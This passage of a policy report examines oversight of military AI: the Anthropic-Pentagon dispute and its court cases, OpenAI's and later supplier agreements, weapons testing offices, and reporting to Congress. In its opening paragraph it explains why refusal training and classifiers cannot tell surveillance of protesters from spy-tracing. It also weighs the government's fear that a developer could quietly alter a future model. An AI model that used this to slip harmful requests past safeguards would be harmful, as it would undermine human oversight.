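A developer's technical safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, adding a classifier, and keeping the model off edge devices. None of these depends on the customer keeping a promise, but training and classifiers work only if the request looks suspicious. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones were near both of two addresses last week. The analyst could be tracing a foreign spy ring or following people who attended a protest. If the table doesn't show whose phones they are, a classifier can't reliably tell which, and blocking every such request would stop a lot of legitimate intelligence work. Metz adds in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, a New York Times explainer, that today's guardrails do not always work as designed.

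A contract can forbid the protest case and permit the spy case, but someone has to notice a breach. On a classified network, the people who know about a breach mostly work for the customer. Even if the company hears of one, the two sides may disagree about whether the use counts as mass surveillance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that a company could at most cancel the service and sue for damages. It could not force the government to keep to the terms. It would also probably need classified records to prove its case in court.

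### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic says its support for the military began that June. The Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The July 2025 agreement was to run for two years. Throughout this period, Anthropic's policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat either restriction as a security risk.

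The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

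US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the operation then made matters worse. The press later reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about the operation had raised "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Lin could not tell from the government's record whether the executive had been asking about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has to ask. Here the government used the supplier's questions as evidence against it, which gives other companies a reason to ask less.

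On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that using this law would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

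The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with engineering support, until the Pentagon had replaced them. Negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

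### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing, and gone beyond what the law allows. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might quietly alter a future version to suit the company's views.

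The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case, under a broader procurement law from 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI lawsuits, quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without a bad motive. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

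They also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces an extract in which they point out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as deliberate subversion, not the open enforcement of a contractor's restrictions.

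The two courts' views of the technology conflict less than their rulings do. Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model already running on a Pentagon system, but it decides how the next one will behave. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. Tests of large models are never complete, so the worry about hidden changes has some basis, but it applies to every developer whose updates the Pentagon wants.

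On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of US lawsuits. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

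In March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Claude never joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

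### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier adds its own rules, commanders have to work under a different set of private restrictions for each one, and in an emergency they may have to ask a company what "mass surveillance" means. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception. The America First Policy Institute was the only group that filed a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument was especially strong in early 2026 because Anthropic was then the Pentagon's only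 supplier of such models for classified systems.

Anthropic argues that suppliers ordinarily set terms and buyers who dislike them can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It also argues that a developer knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and he maintained that operational decisions belong to the military. On this view, the limits are like an engine maker's refusal to certify its engine above a certain altitude, which is not an attempt to direct military operations.

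This reasoning supports the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic did raise a reliability concern about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But it also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a company has no special authority on that question. The best reply is that requiring uses to be "lawful" gives limited protection when the executive branch interprets much of the law itself, often in secret, and Congress is slow to update it.

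Neither argument settles whether the Pentagon could punish the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Rozenshtein told Metz that the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and done nothing more. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that cancelling one agreement would not have removed Claude, because contractors had built it into their own products, and that Hegseth was entitled to prefer "a clean break" to an inquiry into every use. That is a fair practical point, but it would justify telling contractors to remove Claude from military systems, not Hegseth's original ban on doing any business with Anthropic. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words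 point to a different kind of threat.

### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It called its safeguards stronger than Anthropic's and published some of the contract's wording, so outsiders can check part of that claim.

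The wording on weapons is weaker than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not a ban. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that an earlier statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also stopped short of Anthropic's position. OpenAI says the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, even if the government later relaxes them. The published text cites a dated version of the Pentagon's weapons directive, but only for the duty to test systems. The phrase about human control has no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever the policy is at the time.

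The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, the two sides added on 2 March that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", a ban that covers personal data bought from commercial sources. Legal experts told Metz that the Pentagon could still collect Americans' data inadvertently while monitoring foreigners, and then analyse it.

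OpenAI therefore relies heavily on its technical arrangements. It supplies the model only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the device. Cloud-only supply rules out a drone that runs the model on board. But Bloomberg points out that cloud networks, though easier to cut off, can potentially run automated decision-making too. A model on a distant server might still choose targets for weapons that stay connected.

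Anthropic had broad prohibitions but no way to see whether the Pentagon was following them. OpenAI accepted narrower prohibitions and, by its own account, can see more of how the Pentagon uses its models. OpenAI's arrangement looks better for detecting breaches, provided its classifiers and engineers have the access it describes. But they can only enforce the contract's prohibitions, and much of what Anthropic feared could be lawful. Anthropic had turned down a Pentagon offer that included some of the company's own language. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic thought the Pentagon could still ignore the restrictions when it chose to.

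### The May 2026 agreements

In May, the Pentagon cleared eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent reports that they agreed to provide their AI "for lawful operational use". The phrase closely resembles the term Anthropic refused, but it does not show whether any company kept its own safeguards or can see how the military uses its products, or whether OpenAI's February terms carry over.

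The companies also do different jobs. NVIDIA is best known for chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large cloud services. If one company builds a model, another runs the servers and a third, such as Palantir, builds the application, a company that did not help train the model may hold the usage records. The developer would then need contracts with both its partners and the Pentagon to learn anything from those records.

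| Agreement | What quoted text or court records show | What only a party's description shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The two restrictions, and Anthropic's inability to monitor use | Michael's account of how exceptions would have worked |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Clauses on lawful use, autonomous weapons, surveillance and law enforcement | Cloud-only supply, classifiers, cleared engineers, no use by intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
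| Eight companies, May 2026 | The phrase "for lawful operational use" | The plan to deploy on classified networks |

Outsiders depend on documents that reach the press to learn more, such as the contract documents obtained by The Intercept, a US news site. The companies may learn a little more from a working group that OpenAI says the Pentagon plans to set up with AI developers and cloud providers. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would not help them, because it would require companies to report to the Pentagon but not the reverse.

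## Testing and understanding AI inside the armed forces

After a company delivers a model, most of what anyone learns about how it performs in military use stays inside the armed force. Testers find faults that operators should watch for, and operators run into failures that the testers missed. Internal transparency depends on getting these findings to the people who need them.

### From testers to operators and back

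Testers should record which version of a system they tried, in what conditions, and how it failed. The conditions matter as much as the score because results apply only to similar conditions. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without an error. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if all 300 trials took place in daylight, they don't establish how often the system fails at night.

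Lawyers then use the test results to judge whether the armed force may lawfully use the system. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that lawyers normally review a weapon only for its intended circumstances of use. If those circumstances change, the armed force needs new legal advice. Otherwise, commanders may assume that the equipment they receive is lawful, within any limits in the review or the instructions for use. For example, if the instructions omit a restriction to daylight use, a commander has no particular reason to expect problems at night.

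Operators should learn those limits in training. Marijan also wants them to learn how a display can nudge people towards a conclusion. For example, a ranked list of possible targets encourages the operator to start at the top. She adds that military hierarchies can discourage people from questioning a machine, so training has to change habits as well as teach facts.

Once a system is in service, somebody has to keep checking it. Marijan suggests dedicated teams that track performance, investigate anomalies and report back to the developers. Such a team could have caught the faulty update to the truck-spotting software without rerunning any tests, because it would have seen the share of alerts that analysts confirmed fall from 38% to 18%.

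When something goes wrong, investigators need a record of the model version, its settings, the data it received, what the operator saw and what the operator did. Engineers can then run the same version on the same data, such as an image, and change one thing at a time. If an alert disappears when they edit a trailer out of the image, the trailer probably caused it. Without the version number, they may spend weeks studying a version that behaves differently from the one that failed.

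These records should also include near misses, as aviation records do. One analyst may prevent harm by rejecting a false alert, but the next may accept a similar one. US practice looks patchy. Airwars found that US assessments of civilian harm have not covered targeting technology, and GAO found that the Pentagon does not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. A proposed law would create a central repository for AI incidents.

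### Where knowledge gets lost

A central Pentagon office issues guidance on AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines how this works for Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A working council is supposed to connect the organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.

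While the council was not meeting, the Air Force was setting up its own oversight and had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The council now meets again, but it still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

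Classification is another barrier. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment. A team could therefore use the tools to assess a system on an open network, but not on the network where it does its most sensitive work. A fault report may also be classified because the mission was, which keeps it from engineers and testers without clearance. Staff could often avoid this by describing the fault without naming the place or the sensor. For example, a report that "Version 4 mistakes flatbed farm trucks for military ones" would be useful to another unit and reveal little about the mission, though it might still help an enemy.

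Test results also lose value when the setting changes. Marijan describes a proposal to use each system only in environments where it has passed tests, and to recertify it before using it elsewhere. This would work well for a planned move, such as from Ukraine to a desert. But enemies have good reason to deliberately do things the software has not seen before, and the proposal would help less against that.

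A new model version can make several supporting materials out of date at once. If the Pentagon meets its goal of deploying models within 30 days of their public release, the test report, the training course and the legal advice may all describe an older model. Updating them takes staff time, and a different office is usually responsible for each.

From June to August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether there would be any. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles.

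Ten cases cannot represent the 378 that Pentagon officials had counted by February 2026, and they thought the true total was higher. The three people who did not know about monitoring may have had colleagues who did. But they were answering for their organisations about a system they could discuss, so it is a bad sign that they did not know, even if monitoring was planned.

### How much operators need to understand

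People who agree that operators must understand AI often disagree about what this involves. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives an operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. For example, a drone's screen might show which vehicle it is following and its confidence level. Explainability provides information after the fact about the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation, as when an analyst shows that the shape of a trailer made the software classify the vehicle as military.

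The committee expected people in fast-moving operations to rely mainly on the display, and expected explanations to help them understand the system better the next time. When there is time to study a recommendation, such as a proposed plan, both the display and the explanations can affect the decision.

The report cites experimental support for informative displays from a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, in which people decided whether to use a software agent's advice. When the display also showed the agent's reasoning, correct use of the advice rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by a further 14%. Rejecting bad advice is especially important when the advice concerns whom to attack.

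But more information does not always help. In some studies, showing the system's confidence affected how long people took to decide, and too much information sometimes had a negative effect. Other experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely too heavily on a system, even when the explanations contain no meaningful information. Researchers also disagree about when operators should get information. Some want more of it in real time, because operators' training becomes outdated as a system keeps learning. Others think that people in combat are too busy to assess an AI system's performance, and would provide the information in briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards.

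*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that military AI should be both predictable and understandable. Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because it takes account of the person as well as the machine. An explanation that only a programmer can follow does not make a system understandable to a sergeant.

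Even a reliable system is not fully predictable. Holland Michel describes an autonomous drone mapping a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will find. He concludes that users need a good understanding of the system as well as good predictions. How much is enough remains unsettled, and *Mystery Machines*, a UNIDIR article about the study, adds that it was also unclear how to measure or enforce suitable thresholds.

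In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) thinks explanations matter much less to users. He starts with autonomous weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. He argues that predictability is enough for these simpler weapons, because a soldier who knows when such a missile works, and when it does not, can use it responsibly without knowing why. In reply to the tunnel example, he says that nobody can foresee exactly what a soldier will do in an unexplored tunnel either. A commander needs to know how the soldier or the drone will respond to a given situation.

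Wood makes a more cautious case for opaque AI. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If someone is supervising, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an image classifier that produced heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced it. For an image of a dog, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked very similar to the one for "transverse flute".

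He also worries that explanations will tempt armed forces to let people with only general training operate any AI system. He would prefer them to train with a particular system until they can anticipate its behaviour, much as handlers do with military animals. This is good advice for a drone crew, but it is harder to apply to a commercial model that changes every few weeks, because experience with an earlier version may no longer be a good guide.

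Marijan replies that somebody must be able to explain a wrongful strike afterwards. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell whether a possible war crime resulted from a malfunction or a person's decision. Wood accepts that explanations help engineers find the cause of an error, so the two disagree less than it first appears. He is mainly concerned with the soldier using the system, while she is also concerned with the investigation after a strike.

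A harder problem for Wood's view is how users come to know when a system will work. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough if the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. Suppose software has learned to recognise military trucks partly by the muddy tracks in its training images. It could pass every test in the wet season and fail in the dry one. Testers could warn operators in advance if they knew the software relied on mud, but not if they had only the scores. Operators need that warning, though they may not need the explanation behind it.

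Investigators cannot always get a faithful explanation of what a model did. Marijan notes that some methods explain a deep neural network by imitating it with a simpler model, so they only approximate what happened inside it. She quotes an Israeli colonel who said he was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning he could follow and monitor the parts of the process critical to him. After a strike, investigators may learn more from the saved image and the exact model version than from a generated explanation, because engineers can use them to repeat the event and check what changes the result. Investigators also need to know what was on the operator's screen, since an operator who ignored a clear warning bears more responsibility than one who never saw it.

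### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive is also the source of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard behind OpenAI's clause on weapons. It leaves commanders and operators to work out what is appropriate for a given weapon and situation.

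Several of its requirements concern internal transparency. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. The services must train people in what the weapon can and cannot do. Changes after the initial operational tests can require further testing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but no one can waive the legal review.

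The directive is closer to Wood than to his critics on the question of explanations, because its rules for operators stress controls, status and training. But it also includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable methods and data sources. Its biggest gap for commercial AI is its scope. Maven helps people find targets but does not fire at them, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though its errors could contribute to the same deaths.

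### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and oversees its Responsible AI policy. Its predecessor, the Joint AI Center, began in 2018 under the chief information officer. The Pentagon created the CDAO through a December 2021 memo and had it report directly to the deputy secretary of defence to give it more authority.

In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, moved the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) under the under secretary for research and engineering. The official reasons were to unify AI strategy and development, connect research more closely with operations, settle who would fund the main AI platforms, and streamline management. Supporters said the change would bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital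 and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls it "an effective demotion". Shanahan, who led the Joint AI Center, said the force would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority.

His concern has a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, once answered to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this reduced its influence. Congress ordered the unit to report directly to the defence secretary instead. However, making one official responsible for both research and adoption could prevent delays when two offices must agree, though it could also make it harder for staff who find a problem to slow down a project, because the official they report to is responsible for speeding it up.

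The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has few people to raise such problems. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, according to GAO's October review. Bot Mutiny adds that a 2023 memo had authorised the ten posts, including an AI ethicist, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

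Three people cannot closely follow hundreds of AI uses, let alone help each service with its problems. Still, the services do much of the work themselves, and more staff would not necessarily have finished all 29. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter. It has also not yet carried out GAO's older recommendations to define and identify its AI workforce, so it may not know which specialists it already employs.

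The Pentagon has changed what it wants from Responsible AI. In its 2022 plan, it argued that people would adopt AI faster if they could trust it. In its January 2026 strategy, it still aims for fast adoption, but GAO notes that Responsible AI now also means using models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon can reasonably want to set its own limits, but it then needs people inside the department who can apply them.

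### The independent testing office

Operational testing checks whether a weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. The services run most tests, while the office approves test plans for major programmes, assesses the results, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Directive 3000.09 also gives the office a part in judging whether autonomous weapons have been adequately tested.

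On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts were cut from 126 to 30, although only 106 had been filled. The office later regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes a breakdown showing that the recovery was uneven.

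| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because they omit two directorates that the office abolished. One of them had handled emerging technologies, strategic initiatives and policy.

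The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office stopped overseeing some because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, because the contractor managed the database. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

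Even with a full staff, the office could miss many AI products, because its responsibilities centre on major weapon programmes and the Pentagon often buys software through faster routes. One is the middle tier of acquisition, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route in February 2026. Its staff feared that the services might choose the route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly adding these programmes to the office's remit, and consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data.

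Hegseth said the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and help troops get the best systems quickly. He later described his wider approach to buying weapons as "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument is serious, because soldiers who wait years for a drone that jamming cannot stop are also at risk. But if testers miss a fault in a weapon, troops will discover it in operations. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which tests the Pentagon drops, and members of Congress complained in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts.

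GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts, and it found that some of the changes had streamlined the office's work. The risk is still credible because the warnings came from the people doing the assessments and the losses of data and expertise are specific. Those people also have an interest in keeping their office large, so independent evidence on missed faults would be valuable, but it is less likely to emerge with fewer testers.

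Better methods could make up for some of the lost staff. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that programmes should involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated testing suits AI systems that change with every update, but it requires testers throughout the system's life.

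### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's defence ministry published a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, from weapons to office software, and covers a system's whole life, including design, testing and use. A British version of Maven would therefore have to follow it, even though the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover Maven.

JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to provide it. This is close to Holland Michel's position, because the standard depends on the person and the task. A pilot and a maintenance engineer can need different information about the same aircraft. But a hurried project team could also decide that very little understanding is "appropriate".

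The ministry relies on the senior officers for responsible AI in each of its organisations to make sure projects follow the policy. They are close enough to the work to notice problems early, but they belong to the organisations whose projects they check. Britain has no direct equivalent of the American testing office, which is legally required to report to Congress. The British policy covers more kinds of AI, but the American system has a stronger independent check on the major weapons its testing office still oversees.

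## What reaches legislators, courts and the public

The American testing office has a legal duty to report to Congress. Most other officials who know how the Pentagon's AI performs have no such duty, so legislators, courts and the public have to ask for that information. The law gives each of them different powers to obtain it, and the government's legal grounds for refusing also differ.

### Channels and exemptions

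| Channel | What it can compel | What can keep information out |
|---|---|---|
| Report required by law | The facts Congress named, by a deadline | Vague wording, late delivery, secret annexes |
| Closed briefing | Officials' answers, if Congress is willing to use subpoenas or withhold money | Special access limits, and members' duty to keep secrets |
| GAO audit | Access to agency records, with some exceptions for intelligence | Classified findings stay out of the public version |
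| Freedom-of-information request | Existing records, with a right to sue for them | Classification, trade secrets, drafts and internal advice |
| Lawsuit | Documents and testimony relevant to the claim | State secrets privilege, sealed filings, early dismissal |
| Leak or news report | Nothing | Sources' fear of prosecution, and documents that reporters cannot verify |

Members of Congress can read secret documents in secure rooms, and the Pentagon is not entitled to withhold information from them solely because it is classified. But a member who learns something in a closed briefing usually cannot repeat it in public, and may have no cleared adviser who knows enough about AI to suggest a follow-up question.

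Special access programmes, which are secret projects open only to people on an approved list, regardless of clearance, narrow the audience further. The Pentagon reports on them to the defence committees each year, but for the most sensitive ones the defence secretary can waive this report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If an AI targeting tool were part of a waived programme, most of the legislators voting on the programme's budget would not know the tool existed.

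Members of the public rely mainly on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for records. The agency can withhold properly classified material, companies' trade secrets and confidential business information, and internal drafts and advice. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from these. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the requester can sue. The judge can read the withheld pages in private, but judges generally defer to officials on what would harm national security. The act covers only records that exist, so if nobody at Central Command recorded which strikes used Maven, a requester can't get a list of them.

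Lawsuits sometimes make details of military AI public even when they are about something else. Anthropic's lawsuit to overturn a ban put its emails with the Pentagon and the technical limits of Claude Gov on the public record. Lawsuits by relatives of people killed in strikes abroad rarely reach the stage where evidence is disclosed, because US courts have usually dismissed them as matters for the president and Congress.

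Most federal agencies also have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the government disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses in 2025, up 70% in a year. Anyone can find out, for example, that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct". The rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so outsiders have no list of the Pentagon's hundreds of uses, and someone filing a records request may not know which system to ask about. The exemption is easy to defend for weapons, but it also covers payroll and maintenance software.

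### Reports the law already requires

Congress has required increasingly detailed reporting on autonomous weapons over three annual defence acts, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, when the Pentagon waives the directive's senior review for a weapon, it must tell the committees in writing within 30 days which weapon it is, why it granted the waiver, and how long it expects the waiver to last.

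The waiver notice has to be unclassified, although the Pentagon can attach a classified annex. The notice goes to the committees, so the public will see it only if somebody releases it. Basumallik and colleagues also found that nothing requires a second notice if a waiver outlasts its expected end, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual reports. A weapon could therefore stay in service without a full review for years after the committees had read that the exception would be short.

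The 2026 act sets looser requirements for AI models in general. It requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standard method for assessing them by June 2027, and to apply it to the Pentagon's major systems by January 2028. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon may have replaced much of what it now uses before the assessments are due. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used purely for research or testing do not count. This definition would easily cover an office chatbot but exclude a targeting aid with 50 trained operators, even though the targeting aid's mistakes could be far worse.

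The act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for much more advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. At the end of June, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set it up, and the law did not require the Pentagon to tell anyone. It seems that at least one legislator needs to keep asking about a statutory deadline. Senator Banks had written to Hegseth in March to request a staff briefing within 60 days.

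### The Intercept's lawsuit

None of these reports covers the Pentagon's agreements with its suppliers of frontier AI. The Intercept sued for those contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September 2026, it had obtained more than 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including later amendments. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

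The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes deals that are closer to joint projects than to the software purchases the official announcements had suggested. All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, take part in simulated crises, and comment on the department's AI strategy. In return, they could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for future AI adoption. Some of these exchanges would be in classified settings.

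Under the agreements, a company could learn a good deal about what the Pentagon wanted AI to do, so it is not quite true that developers know almost nothing about their military customers. But a company would not necessarily learn how the Pentagon had used the AI. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he did not know.

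The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, on the grounds that they best understand the technology being developed. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and stressed dangers that suit their business, and she would rely on independent assessors instead. Still, the forecasts could help the Pentagon's own testers decide what to check.

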